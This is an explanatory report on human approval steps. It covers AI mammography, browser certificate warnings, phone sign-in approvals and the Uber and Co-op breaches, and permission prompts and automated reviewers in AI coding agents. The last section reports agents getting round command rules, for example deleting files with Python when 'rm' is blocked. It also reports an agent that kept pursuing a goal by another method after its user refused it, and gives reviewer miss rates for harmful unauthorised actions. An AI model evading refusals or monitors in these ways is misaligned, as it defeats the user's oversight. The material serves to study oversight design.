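Transpara's manufacturer, ScreenPoint Medical, overstates the program's advantage. Its *New research examines autonomous AI reading of mammograms* (2026) compares 11 cancers missed with the program to 54 missed without it. The 11 include only cancers in images that no radiologist read. The AI procedure missed another 13 in images that radiologists did read, so the fair comparison is 24 to 54.

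Nine of the 11 cancers missed in unread images were in women who had tomosynthesis, a three-dimensional form of mammography. That is about one cancer per 1,000 of the roughly 9,150 unread tomosynthesis images. The other two were among some 10,800 unread ordinary mammograms. A program may therefore be safe enough to use alone on one type of image but not on another.

The cut-off score matters even more. If the Swedish screening sites had left images with scores up to 7 unread, they would have missed six of the 244 cancers found in the first analysis. With a cut-off of 9, they would have missed 36. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* (Bernstein, Chung and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for choosing the cut-off and applies it to 114,229 mammograms.

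The Córdoba trial could not measure interval cancers because every woman also had the standard double reading. It shows how many cancers two radiologists would have found in the unread images, but not how many they would also have missed. Reading without a human remains experimental, and ScreenPoint Medical says its American and European approvals cover Transpara only as an aid to a physician.

### When the program is wrong

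A low score can also mislead a radiologist who does read the image. In Dratsch and colleagues' *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings by almost half, even among very experienced radiologists. The experiment was an extreme case, because 30% of the suggestions in its main part were wrong. It also used ratings on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, and a radiologist can choose the wrong category but still decide correctly whether to recall the patient.

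*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) tested readers with a real AI product. Ten readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, examined 60 cases without AI, then the same cases with it six weeks later. For the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on points in these images slightly less often when using the AI.

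False alarms had no such effect. For 14 healthy women whom the program had wrongly flagged, the median share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which six of the ten readers marked a suspicious area without AI, but only two did with it. The readers had seen the cases before, which may account for some of this improvement.

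Experience may protect readers better against a program's false alarms than against its misses. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a test on brain scans where the program had marked aneurysms that did not exist. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of these scans as normal without AI and 23% with it, while very experienced readers rated 63% as normal both times. Experience helps a reader reject a marked spot that looks harmless. But when the program misses a cancer, there is no mark to reject, and the reader has to keep searching an image that seems clear.

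These experiments don't contradict the good results from Sweden, because programs miss far fewer cancers in practice than in the tests. The researchers in the British test chose cases so that the program had missed 14 of the 40 cancers. Suppose a program misses 15 of every 100 cancers. At the rates in that test, readers would find about 11 of those 15 without the program and six with it, a loss of five. Screening would still improve if the program helped readers find more than five extra cancers among the other 85.

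Lång and colleagues took the unchanged false positive rate in MASAI as a sign that seeing the scores had not caused harmful automation bias. But the false positive rate measures only one kind of error. A radiologist who relaxes when the score is low will miss cancers without recalling more healthy women. Interval cancers are a better test, and they showed no clear increase.

Comparing the two trials is also mildly reassuring about whether the Swedish radiologists kept looking for cancer in low-risk mammograms. In Córdoba, pairs of radiologists who had not seen the scores found two cancers among about 10,800 low-risk ordinary mammograms, or 0.19 per 1,000. In Sweden, single radiologists who knew the scores found 0.20 per 1,000. Both rates are based on very few cancers, and the populations were different.

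Radiologists could reduce the risk by judging an image before they see any output from the program. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane, a breast radiologist in Milan, calls this the cheapest protection available. In MASAI, radiologists judged the image before seeing the program's marks, but not before seeing its scores. Pesapane also points to an earlier generation of detection software that American hospitals adopted widely. Later studies of hundreds of thousands of women failed to find the benefit the hospitals had assumed.

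### Whether a person and a machine beat the better of the two

A radiologist with AI can do better than two radiologists without it and still do worse than the AI would alone, in which case the human review makes the results worse. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone examined this possibility across many kinds of task in a 2024 meta-analysis. MIT Sloan reports that they analysed 370 results from 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

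On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. The gap was small but statistically significant, at 0.23 standard deviations. People with AI can do better than people alone and still do worse than AI alone, so this gap does not mean that AI made people worse at their work.

Combining people with AI tended to help when people alone were better than AI alone, and to hurt when the AI was better. It also hurt performance on decision tasks and did better on tasks that involved creating something, such as a text. One plausible explanation is that people who are better than the machine can usually recognise its mistakes, while people who are worse overrule it at the wrong times. Approval steps are decision tasks, so they fall into the less favourable group.

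The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023, according to The Living Library, and used much weaker AI than is now available. But better AI will not necessarily make combinations of people and AI more successful. Adding a person lowered performance on tasks where the AI outperformed people, and as AI improves, there are more of these tasks.

People may also need time to learn when to trust a system. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) revisits the meta-analysis and calls for experiments that test whether people learn to work with AI. Radiologists get only part of the feedback they would need to learn this. They can soon find out whether a woman they recalled had cancer, but a cancer they missed may not appear for two years.

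Newer studies of mammography mostly compare radiologists with and without AI. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists reading a set of 150 examinations distinguished cancers from healthy breasts more accurately with AI. Pesapane mentions a study from July 2026 in which AI brought the detection rate of general radiologists closer to that of breast specialists. Neither comparison shows whether the program would have done better alone.

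MASAI had no group in which the program decided alone, but its results suggest where a radiologist is most useful. In the AI group, radiologists added little by reading images with scores of 1 to 7. They added much more by dismissing most of the program's strongest warnings, which spared many women further tests. Lång told Allegretto, in *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, cuts workload*, that the team is now running the program on the control group's images. Radiologists read those images without AI, so the comparison should help show which cancers they missed that the program would have flagged, and which they found that the program would have scored low.

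## Browser certificate warnings that users cannot dismiss

A web browser shows a certificate warning when it cannot confirm that it has reached the right website, and it lets the user decide whether to continue. The user has much less to go on than a radiologist, who can often reject a program's false alarm by looking at the image again. For some websites, browsers no longer offer this choice and end the connection instead.

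### What a certificate proves

When a web address begins with "https", the browser encrypts the data it exchanges with the site so that nobody else on the network can read or change it. Encryption doesn't protect the user if the browser is connected to an attacker posing as the site, so sites identify themselves with a certificate, a digital document that links the site's name to an encryption key.

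*Where the Wild Warnings Are* (Acer, Stark and colleagues, 2017) describes how browsers check certificates. A site's administrator gets its certificate signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that browsers trust. On each new connection, the browser checks that the signature leads back to a trusted authority, that the certificate covers the address the user wanted, and that it has not expired. If any check fails, the browser shows a warning instead of the page.

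A valid certificate does not prove that a site is honest. A phishing site, which imitates a real one to collect passwords, can have a valid certificate for its own address.

A warning may mean that someone is intercepting the connection. Felt, Ainslie and colleagues, in *Improving SSL Warnings* (SSL is an older name for the connection's encryption), mention warnings that alerted people in China to attacks on Google and GitHub. If a user continues during such an attack, the attacker can read and alter the data passing between the user and the site.

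### Why most warnings are false alarms

Acer and colleagues studied 361 million error reports that volunteers' Chrome browsers sent between April 2016 and March 2017. Their software found at least one cause for 63% of the reports. Website mistakes caused about half of these errors, and problems with the user's device or network caused the rest.

| Share of error reports with each cause | Windows | Android |
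|---|---|---|
| The device's clock was wrong | 33.5% | 8.5% |
| The site left out certificates linking its own to a trusted authority | 1.3% | 35.8% |
| The site's certificate was for a different name | 11.7% | 9.8% |
| No trusted authority had signed the site's certificate | 6.1% | 6.0% |
| The site's certificate was out of date | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| An office or school filter intercepted the connection | 6.6% | 1.2% |
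| A Wi-Fi login page intercepted the connection | 0.9% | 2.1% |

A wrong clock on a user's device causes a warning by making a valid certificate look expired or not yet valid. Governments ran 65 of the 100 sites whose own mistakes produced the most reports. People who want to pay their taxes on such a site have to ignore the warning, which teaches them to ignore others.

The reports cannot show how rare attacks are, because an attacker who controls the connection can also block the report. In *A Week to Remember*, Weinberger and Felt believe that false alarms are much more common than attacks but acknowledge that nobody knows the actual base rate, which is p in the formula.

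Chrome's developers could remove some false alarms without asking the user anything. After Chrome began fetching missing certificates itself on Android, the share of errors they caused there fell from 36% to 3%. For wrong clocks, Chrome introduced a page that explained the problem and offered no way to continue. Users could fix their clocks without judging whether someone was attacking their connection. They did so in 53% of cases with this page, compared with 3.9% with Chrome's general warning. Chrome used a rough test to choose which page to show, so the clock errors may have differed between the two groups, but the gap is very large.

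### How often people continue

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, recorded how people responded to 25.4 million certificate, phishing and malware warnings in Chrome and Firefox in May and June 2013.

| Share of warnings that users clicked through | Firefox | Chrome |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

The Firefox figure for certificate errors is based on at most 10,976 warnings in a test version of the browser, while Chrome's is based on millions. In both browsers, people were much more likely to heed warnings about malware and phishing, which were almost always correct. People may learn which warnings to believe, but the warnings also looked different, which could explain some of the gap.

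Part of the gap between the browsers' click-through rates arises because Firefox normally remembered a decision to continue, while Chrome showed the warning again. Akhawe and Felt give the example of someone who leaves one faulty site but continues to a second one nine times. For the same behavior, Firefox would show two warnings and record a click-through rate of 50%, while Chrome would show ten and record 90%.

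Of the Chrome users who continued past a certificate warning, 47% did so within 1.5 seconds, while 47% of those who left did so within 3.5 seconds. People clicked through the most common type of error fastest and most often.

Like the override rate for drug alerts, the click-through rate does not measure the share of real attacks that users catch, because these records do not show which warnings came from real attacks.

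### Better warnings

In 2014 Felt and colleagues tested a new warning in pre-release versions of Chrome. It had simpler wording, a bright blue button for leaving and a link to continue that appeared only after the user clicked "Advanced". With the old warning, 30.9% of users left. The new wording in the old layout raised this to 32.1%, and the new wording and layout together to 58.3%. When Google released the new warning to everyone, the share who left rose from 37% to 62%.

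The new warning did not make people much better at judging the danger. Felt and colleagues asked survey respondents what might happen to someone who ignored the warning while checking email, and offered two answers, malware or a hacker reading the messages. Only 49% chose the hacker, the correct answer, which is no better than guessing. The layout therefore probably raised both the catch rate and the false rejection rate by making it easier to leave than to continue.

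Weinberger and Felt tested how long Chrome should store a user's decision to continue past a certificate warning. Users heeded 56% of warnings when Chrome deleted the decision at the end of each browser session, 70% when it kept the decision for a week, and 75% when it kept it for three months. As with drug alerts, some of the increase occurred because people who would have clicked through again no longer saw the warning, so those click-throughs were not counted.

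Remembering a user's decision for longer also prolongs the harm if the decision was wrong. When users saw the same warning again after their decision to continue had expired, 16% left under the session rule, 21% under the one-week rule and 26% under the three-month rule. Weinberger and Felt took this as a sign that some people regretted continuing. Chrome adopted the one-week rule in 2015.

### Attention that fades and partly recovers

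Repeated warnings also lose their effect through habituation. *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain* (Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues) found that activity in the brain's visual areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning. *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (Vance, Jenkins and colleagues) then tracked habituation over several days.

Researchers scanned the brains of 15 people on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, they saw 40 security warnings four times each, mixed with pictures of ordinary software. The participants' responses weakened during each session and over the week. Their attention recovered somewhat overnight, but not enough to make up for the decline. Warnings that changed colour, moved or gained a symbol held attention better, but did not improve the overnight recovery.

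In a second experiment, 102 students chose apps for three weeks from an online store that the researchers had secretly built. The students had passed a quiz on four permissions they must never accept, such as letting an app delete their photos. They saw about five permission warnings per weekday, and more than a third of these listed a forbidden permission.

The researchers knew which apps the students should refuse, so they could measure the share of those apps that students caught. That share fell from 87% at the start to 55% by the end among students whose warnings always looked the same, and to 76% among those whose warnings changed. It fell even though the students saw a far higher proportion of cases to refuse than most approvers do. However, the students may also have grown tired of the task or noticed that nothing bad happened when they accepted.

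Certificate warnings may lose their effect more slowly because people see fewer of them. Felt and colleagues reported that most Chrome users saw at most one a month, and that the share who left instead of continuing to the site was still 61% about four months after the new design appeared.

### Ending the connection without asking

However well a warning works, an attacker can hope that the user will click through it. HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS) removes that possibility for websites that choose to use it. Hodges, Jackson and Barth (2012), in *HTTP Strict Transport Security (HSTS)*, set out the rule in an internet standard, RFC 6797. It works as follows:

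1. A user visits the site over a secure connection with no errors. The site's reply tells the browser to use only secure connections for a set period, such as 90 days.
2. The browser stores the site's name and the period. The site usually repeats the instruction on later visits, which restarts the period.
3. If the user later types or clicks an unencrypted "http" address for the site, the browser changes it to "https" before contacting the site.
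4. If the certificate then fails any check, the browser ends the connection and gives the user no option to continue.

The third step closes a gap in certificate warnings. An unencrypted connection uses no certificate, so an attacker can intercept the connection without triggering a warning.

Hodges and colleagues call the last step "no user recourse". They argue that it leaves "no chance to 'fool' users into making the wrong decision". The site's owner, who knows whether the site is supposed to have a valid certificate, makes the decision in advance instead. By contrast, in 2016 one browser, UC Mini, blocked access on every certificate error, so its users could not reach misconfigured sites even if the owners had never promised a secure connection.

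HSTS stops every attack that causes a certificate error on a site the browser knows is protected. But on a first visit, the browser has not yet received the site's HSTS instruction, so browser makers include a built-in list of protected sites. If a site is not on the list, a frustrated user may be able to get past the block by switching to a browser that has never visited it. HSTS also does not stop phishing, so a fake site can still collect passwords and the codes or approvals that people use to sign in.

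### Adoption and browser defaults in 2026

Akhawe and Felt found that 20% of Chrome's certificate warnings in 2013 offered no way to continue, compared with 1% of Firefox's. Chrome came with built-in protection for sites such as Google, PayPal and Twitter, while Firefox had little such protection. Acer and colleagues noted that by 2017, HSTS also prevented users of modern browsers from clicking through certificate warnings on Facebook.

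Secure connections have since become normal. Engadget's *Google Chrome will finally default to secure HTTPS connections starting in April* reports that they have accounted for 95% to 99% of page visits in Chrome since 2020. But visitors may still be able to click through a certificate warning on a site that offers secure connections without using HSTS.

Google (2025) announced that Chrome 154, planned for October 2026, would add an approval step by default, asking users for permission before their first visit to any public site without a secure connection. Its reason was that attackers can hijack an unencrypted link and send the user to a page of their choice. Heise online's *Chrome to warn about HTTP connections by default from 2026* says users can bypass the warning. PPC Land's *Chrome enforces secure connections by default in October 2026* says sites on private networks would at first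 be exempt.

A hard block would be difficult to justify here because it would cut people off from every public site that has never offered a secure connection, including harmless ones. Asking only before the first visit reduces the number of prompts, which should slow habituation, but the user still has little information to judge the risk.

### When a site locks out its own visitors

HSTS turns some small mistakes into outages. In the reports that Acer and colleagues studied, 57% of expired certificates were less than 30 days out of date, which suggests that many owners had simply been slow to renew. Visitors to such a site can normally click through the warning, but if the site uses HSTS, returning visitors cannot get in until the owner installs a valid certificate.

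The owner cannot avoid this by going back to unencrypted pages, because browsers will keep changing the address to "https". Leaving the instruction out of the site's replies does not help either, because browsers follow it until it expires. The owner can change the instruction, but browsers accept the change only over a secure connection without errors, which the site lacks.

An owner can also apply the rule too widely. Hodges and colleagues describe a certificate authority that extends HSTS to every address under its main one. If its service for checking cancelled certificates runs without encryption at one of those addresses, browsers that follow the rule can no longer use the service. The standard therefore suggests that website software set the period to zero by default, so that owners have to turn HSTS on deliberately.

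A wrong device clock or a Wi-Fi login page can make a correctly run HSTS site unreachable. Browsers can make these lockouts easier to resolve by keeping the block but telling users what they can fix, as Chrome does on its clock error page.

### Why HSTS survived and key pinning did not

HSTS offers no protection if an attacker obtains a valid certificate for someone else's site, for example by deceiving a certificate authority, because the browser finds no error. Public key pinning addressed this danger. A site gave the browser a list of encryption keys, and on later visits the browser rejected any certificate that depended on none of them, even if a trusted authority had signed it. Weinberger and Felt explain that users generally could not override the resulting error. Browsers later dropped pinning.

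HSTS and key pinning differ most in how a site owner recovers from a mistake, which probably explains much of why browsers kept HSTS and dropped pinning. The owner of an HSTS site with an expired certificate can get a new one from any trusted authority, and visitors can return as soon as the site starts using it. If the owner of a pinned site lost the listed keys, browsers would reject any new certificate until the pinning period ended. The owner could list a spare key in advance, but had to keep it safe and be able to find it in an emergency.

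Attackers could also have abused pinning. An attacker who briefly controlled a site could have made browsers accept only the attacker's keys, and visitors would have remained locked out after the owner regained control. An attacker who misused HSTS in the same way could only force the site to use secure connections, which most owners can provide.

In the formula, pinning had a smaller p than HSTS because it guarded against a rarer kind of attack, and a much larger D because a single mistake could lock a site's regular visitors out for weeks. A site's owner could reasonably accept an occasional short outage under HSTS for protection against anyone who controls a Wi-Fi network, but fewer owners had reason to risk a weeks-long outage under pinning to guard against a dishonest or careless certificate authority.

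## Sign-in requests approved on a phone

Many services require a second proof of identity after the password. Often this is an approval step in which the service sends a request to an app on the account owner's phone, and the owner allows or denies the sign-in.

The service sends a request to the user's phone whenever somebody enters the right password, so anyone who has stolen the password can trigger one. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, says in its guide *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* that attackers can generate hundreds of requests in a short time. The user may accept one by accident or just to make them stop. Drug alerts cause fatigue as a side effect of their design, but here an attacker can cause it on purpose.

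### The Uber breach

In September 2022 an attacker entered the internal systems of Uber, the ride-hailing company, through a contractor's account. Uber's *Security update* (2022) says the attacker had probably bought the contractor's password after malware on the contractor's own device exposed it. The attacker tried to sign in repeatedly, and each attempt sent the contractor an approval request. These requests kept the attacker out at first, but the contractor eventually accepted one.

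The attacker then reached several other employees' accounts, gained wider access to internal tools and posted a message to the whole company. The attacker also downloaded some internal messages and information from a tool for managing invoices. Uber had found no sign that the attacker had reached customers' data or changed its code, though its investigation was still under way.

A high refusal rate gives little protection if the attacker can keep sending requests. If a user refuses each false request with probability h, and the answers are independent, the chance of refusing all n requests is hⁿ. A user who refuses 99% of false requests has a 90% chance of refusing ten in a row, but only a 37% chance of refusing 100. In practice the answers are related, because some people become suspicious after the first few requests and others give in.

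Weinert (2022), then Microsoft's director of identity security, reported in *Defend your users from MFA fatigue attacks* that about 1% of users accept a simple approval request on the first try. At that rate, an attacker with 100 people's passwords could expect one of them to accept the first request.

The request still made Uber safer than a password alone, which would have let the attacker in at the first attempt. The main weakness was that the attacker could try again after each refusal. As Weinert points out, repeated requests that the user did not start mean someone else has the password. The system can respond to a refused, suspicious sign-in by requiring a new password, which stops further requests. NIST, the American standards agency, also advises services to limit how many requests they send.

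### Typing a number

Number matching makes accidental approval much harder. The sign-in screen shows a number (two digits in Microsoft's version) that the user must type into the phone. A user who did not start the sign-in cannot see the number, so an attacker has to contact them and persuade them to type it, which takes more work and may arouse suspicion.

Microsoft tested number matching in customers' live systems while also showing users the sign-in's location and the app involved. Weinert reports that the combination eliminated repeated-request attacks, but does not give the number of users or attacks, or separate the effect of number matching from that of the added information. The result is still plausible, because a single tap no longer approves a sign-in. Microsoft later required number matching for requests sent to its Authenticator app, according to ITPro's *Microsoft Authenticator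 mandates number matching to counter MFA fatigue attacks*.

NIST's current guidelines no longer accept sign-ins that the user approves by comparing two numbers and tapping, because people may tap without comparing them. Choosing the right number from a short list isn't enough either, since someone guessing among three numbers would be right a third of the time. The user has to supply something rather than just agree, like a nurse who calculates a dose before seeing a colleague's answer.

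Number matching fails if the user is on a fake sign-in page. The criminals behind the page can enter the user's password on the real site and show the user the number that appears there. The user then types that number into the phone, believing the sign-in is their own. NIST therefore does not count number matching as resistant to phishing.

### Letting the device check the site

Passkeys take this judgement away from the user. When someone creates a passkey, their device generates a pair of cryptographic keys, gives one to the website and keeps the other secret. The device will use the secret key only for that site's address. At each sign-in, the site sends a random value, the device signs it with the secret key, and the site checks the signature.

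A fake site has a different address, so the device has no key to use there, however convincing the page looks. This protects users even when a phishing site doesn't trigger a certificate warning. A security key is a small separate device that works the same way.

| Design | What the user has to judge | Request the user did not start | Fake sign-in page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no request | Whether the sign-in is their own | One tap lets the attacker in | Does not stop a user who believes the page |
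| Number matching | Whether the page or person giving the number is genuine | The user has no number to type | The page can pass on the real number |
| Passkey or security key | Whether they want to sign in | Knowing the password does not trigger a request | The device has no key for that address |

Users still touch the device or unlock it with a fingerprint or PIN, but they no longer have to spot a wrong web address, which is the judgement phishing exploits.

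### What Google measured

*Evaluating Login Challenges as a Defense Against Account Takeover* (Doerfler, Marincenko and colleagues, 2019) measured how often each kind of identity check kept attackers out of Google accounts. It covered more than 350,000 hijacking attempts, mostly from February to May 2018, in which Google had found the sign-in suspicious and demanded further proof of identity.

| Share of challenges that stopped the attacker | Automated attacks | Phishing | Targeted attacks |
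|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the last sign-in location | 100% | 10% | – |
| Naming the phone number on file | 100% | 26% | 50% |
| Code sent by text message | 100% | 96% | 76% |
| Code from an app | 100% | 94% | – |
| Yes-or-no request on a phone | 100% | 99% | 90% |
| Security key | 100% | 100% | – |

The yes-or-no request did better than a texted code. Doerfler and colleagues think one reason is that the request showed the type and location of the device trying to sign in, so a user in London could notice that the sign-in came from another country. The text message contained only a code, which the victim could hand over without learning anything about the attacker.

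These figures make the yes-or-no request look somewhat better than it was. The researchers counted an attack as stopped if the attacker skipped the challenge to try another. In the targeted attacks, attackers skipped 43% of the phone requests. They got past roughly one in six of the rest, although the sample was small. The figures are also for individual challenges, and some successful targeted attackers faced as many as nine. The study took place before attacks by repeated request became common.

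The perfect score for security keys is based on very little data. Its margin of error for phishing was 28 percentage points, and the study included only two targeted attacks on accounts with security keys, both of which failed. In *New research*, Google's public summary, Thomas and Moscicki (2019) report that nobody who relied only on security keys fell victim to targeted phishing during the investigation. The case for security keys depends more on how they work than on these results.

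Extra proof also kept out genuine users. Google challenged a random sample of people signing in from a familiar device or network, and only 35% passed the yes-or-no request. Most of the others gave up or chose another method, perhaps because a "Skip" button appeared after five seconds. Among those who answered, about 7% failed to approve their own sign-in. Thomas and Moscicki report that 38% of users did not have their phone with them when challenged. Across the study, more than 97% of users still got into their accounts within a short time.

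### Passkeys in 2025 and 2026

Passkeys seem to reduce failed sign-ins. The FIDO Alliance (2025), the industry group that promotes them, reports that 93% of passkey sign-ins succeeded, compared with 63% for other methods. The data came from large companies that had already adopted passkeys, including Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so results may differ at other services.

At these companies, 93% of accounts could use a passkey, 36% had one, and 26% of sign-ins used one, according to FIDO Alliance's *FIDO Passkey Index October 2025* (2025). By 2026 about 5 billion passkeys were in use. In FIDO Alliance's *The State of Passkeys 2026* (2026), 75% of 11,000 adults surveyed in ten countries had enabled a passkey on at least one account. In a separate survey of organisations with at least 500 employees, 68% were deploying, piloting or rolling out passkeys for staff.

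Only 49% of people regularly use passkeys where they are available, according to FIDO Alliance (2026), so services usually have to accept another sign-in method as well. If an account has a passkey but still accepts a password and a yes-or-no request, an attacker can target those instead. In 2018, Google's system reduced this risk by stopping anyone who failed a challenge from switching to a weaker kind.

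### Attacks that remain

According to Microsoft's *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025), a second proof of identity can block more than 99% of identity-based attacks. The figure is high mostly because the attacks are simple. More than 97% of them involve guessing passwords, according to Help Net Security's *What Microsoft’s 2025 report reveals about the new rules of engagement in cyberdefense*. If a second proof stopped all of those, it could miss a third of the remaining 3% and still block 99% of identity-based attacks.

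That small remainder includes attacks that deceive people, such as device code phishing, which Microsoft (2025) calls "the next generation of credential theft". A criminal persuades someone to authorise the criminal's device on a genuine sign-in page, so a passkey may not help. The victim is in much the same position as a bank customer tricked into making a payment.

Other attacks avoid the sign-in page. Microsoft (2026) reports that impersonation still works, as do "ClickFix" scams, which trick people into running harmful commands on their own computers. It also ranks passkeys and other phishing-resistant methods among the best safeguards.

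### The help desk at Co-op

People lose phones and forget passwords, so every service needs a way to restore access. Company employees usually ask the help desk, where someone decides whether the caller is who they claim to be. This is also an approval step, and an attacker can trigger it with a phone call.

In April 2025 attackers used this route at Co-op, a British retailer. Rob Elsey, Co-op's head of technology, told members of Parliament that the attackers impersonated an employee and answered several security questions correctly, and that Co-op then reset the employee's account (Business and Trade Sub-Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2025). Claims Journal's *M&S, Co-op Cyberattackers Duped IT Help Desks into Resetting Passwords* (2025) reports that the attackers deceived the help desk.

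About an hour after the reset, the attackers began misusing the account. Co-op's software detected this within minutes and restricted the account, and the company later stopped the attackers from deploying ransomware. But the attackers had already copied personal data, and a later check could not undo that. City AM's *Co-op takes £126m knock from cyber attack as boss quits* (2026) reports that they took data on all 6.5 million members.

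Co-op also had to shut down some of its systems to contain the attack. Co-op (2026) estimates that this cost it £285 million in revenue and £107 million in profit. Its shops stayed open and its payment systems kept working because they were separate from the part of the network under attack.

Marks & Spencer, another British retailer, suffered a similar attack that month. Its chairman, Archie Norman, told the Business and Trade Sub-Committee that the attackers got in through "sophisticated impersonation" involving a third party. The company's two-factor sign-in did not keep them out.

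A help-desk employee is less able to judge whether a request is genuine than a user who receives one on a phone. Uber's contractor could have known that the sign-in was not their own, but a help-desk employee depends on what the caller says.

Security questions do little to distinguish genuine users from attackers. Among people who tried to answer one in Google's account recovery data, genuine users were right 38% of the time and phishers 22%. Companies ask different questions, and an attacker who has researched one employee may do better than Google's phishers did.

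### Closing one way in and leaving another

An attacker can take over an account through either sign-in or account recovery, whereas checks in series must all be passed. Suppose an attacker who has a password gets past the phone request 1% of the time and deceives the help desk 10% of the time. If the two outcomes are unrelated, an attacker who tries both succeeds 10.9% of the time. Even if switching to passkeys closed off the sign-in route completely, the attacker would still succeed 10% of the time through the help desk.

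The switch would still be worthwhile, because many attackers never phone anyone. Software can test millions of stolen passwords with little effort, while impersonating an employee takes time and some knowledge of the victim. That difference may shrink as AI makes impersonation faster and easier to personalise. An organisation that removes the approval step from sign-in should strengthen account recovery at the same time, because the remaining attackers will probably turn to it.

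Passkeys can give help desks more time to check each account reset. The FIDO Alliance's 2025 figures show 81% fewer sign-in problems reaching help desks. With the same reduction, a desk that handled 1,000 resets a month would handle 190, and its staff could spend about five times as long on each. If one request a month still came from an attacker, the share of requests from attackers would rise from one in 1,000 to one in 190, so the extra care would matter more.

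Organisations cannot abolish account recovery, because anyone who lost their only passkey would lose the account for good. They can reduce the need for it by having employees register a second passkey or security key in advance. Cloud accounts can also copy passkeys between a person's devices, but an attacker who takes over the account may obtain the passkeys. NIST does not allow copyable keys at its highest security level.

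For the recoveries that remain, the help desk can call the employee back on a number it already has, as companies do to check a supplier's new bank details. It can also limit what an account can do for a few hours after a reset and notify the employee through a separate channel. At Co-op, where the attackers waited about an hour before misusing the account, this could have given the real employee time to object. Employees who really had forgotten their passwords would lose a few hours of work.

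## Permission prompts in AI coding agents

A coding agent is an AI program that writes and tests software. The user describes a task, such as fixing a bug in a website, and the agent reads files, edits them and runs commands until it finishes. It usually has the same access to the computer as the user, so one wrong command can delete files, leak a password or damage a live database.

Many agents therefore pause before running a command and show the user a permission prompt. These prompts are harder to answer than a sign-in request on a phone. People know whether they are trying to sign in, but to judge a command they have to work out what it will do, whether the task requires it and whether they could undo its effects. Some users face dozens of these decisions a day.

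### What can replace the prompt

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files the agent can change and which websites it can reach. The operating system enforces these limits whatever command the agent runs, so a sandbox is a form of hard block. Anthropic added sandboxing to its agent Claude Code in October 2025 and described it in *Beyond permission prompts* (2025). Anthropic warns in its documentation that an agent with internet access can still leak any data it can read, and that one with write access to the project can still damage the code there.

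Users can also set standing rules that allow certain commands, forbid them or require approval for them. These rules usually match the text of a command, but agents can often get the same result with different text. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rule against "rm", the usual command for deleting a file, does not stop an agent from deleting the file with a line of Python.

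Users often write permission rules that are too broad. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026 about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allowed any Python program, which is almost the same as allowing everything.

A second AI model can also serve as an automated reviewer. OpenAI's agent Codex works freely inside a sandbox, and a separate reviewer agent decides whether Codex may act outside it, as Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the sandbox's limits on files and internet access stay the same whether a person or the reviewer agent makes that decision.

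Some users choose no check at all. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that skips permission prompts.

### How users respond to prompts

Claude Code's users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so the 3% refusal rate doesn't measure how often users catch harmful ones. However, users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks.

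Anthropic takes the contrast as a sign that people examine plans more closely. This is plausible, because a plan appears before the work begins and is easier to understand than a series of commands. But users may also reject a safe plan because they prefer a different approach, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch unsafe plans either.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered questions about permission prompts. Of those 107, 47.7% said they read the requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that reading every request defeats the purpose of working faster, "because every 10 seconds I have to click something".

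These figures come from volunteers describing their own behaviour, and people who approve out of habit may not realise how little they read. The survey does suggest that attention varies with the request, since about 77% said they look more closely when an agent asks to write or delete something or gain wider access.

Refusing a command may not stop the agent from pursuing the same goal. After one interviewee refused several requests, the agent stopped asking and continued by another method. The interviewee could not tell whether the new method respected the refusals. An agent that finds a safer route is doing what its designers intended, but the user may have objected to the goal itself.

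### Anthropic's automated reviewer

Anthropic calls its automated reviewer "auto mode". In August 2026 it became the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is the built-in starting mode on every plan from version 2.1.283. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains how it works:

1. Actions that only read or search run immediately. So do edits to files inside the project, which the user can review and reverse later.
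2. A fast filter checks most other actions, including commands. It gives a yes-or-no answer, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
3. If the filter objects, the model takes a slower second look and reasons about the action before deciding.
4. If the model still objects, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, control returns to the user.

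The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations or the files and web pages the agent has read. Anthropic left these out so that neither the agent's arguments nor an attacker's hidden instructions could influence the decision.

With the second look, the reviewer blocks far fewer ordinary actions but misses more harmful ones. In a test on 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's employees, the fast filter alone would have blocked 850, while the two stages together blocked about 40. Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do something harmful that its user had not authorised. The share missed rose from 6.6% with the filter alone to 17% with both stages. With so few cases, the true miss rate for the two stages could be from about 9% to 30%.

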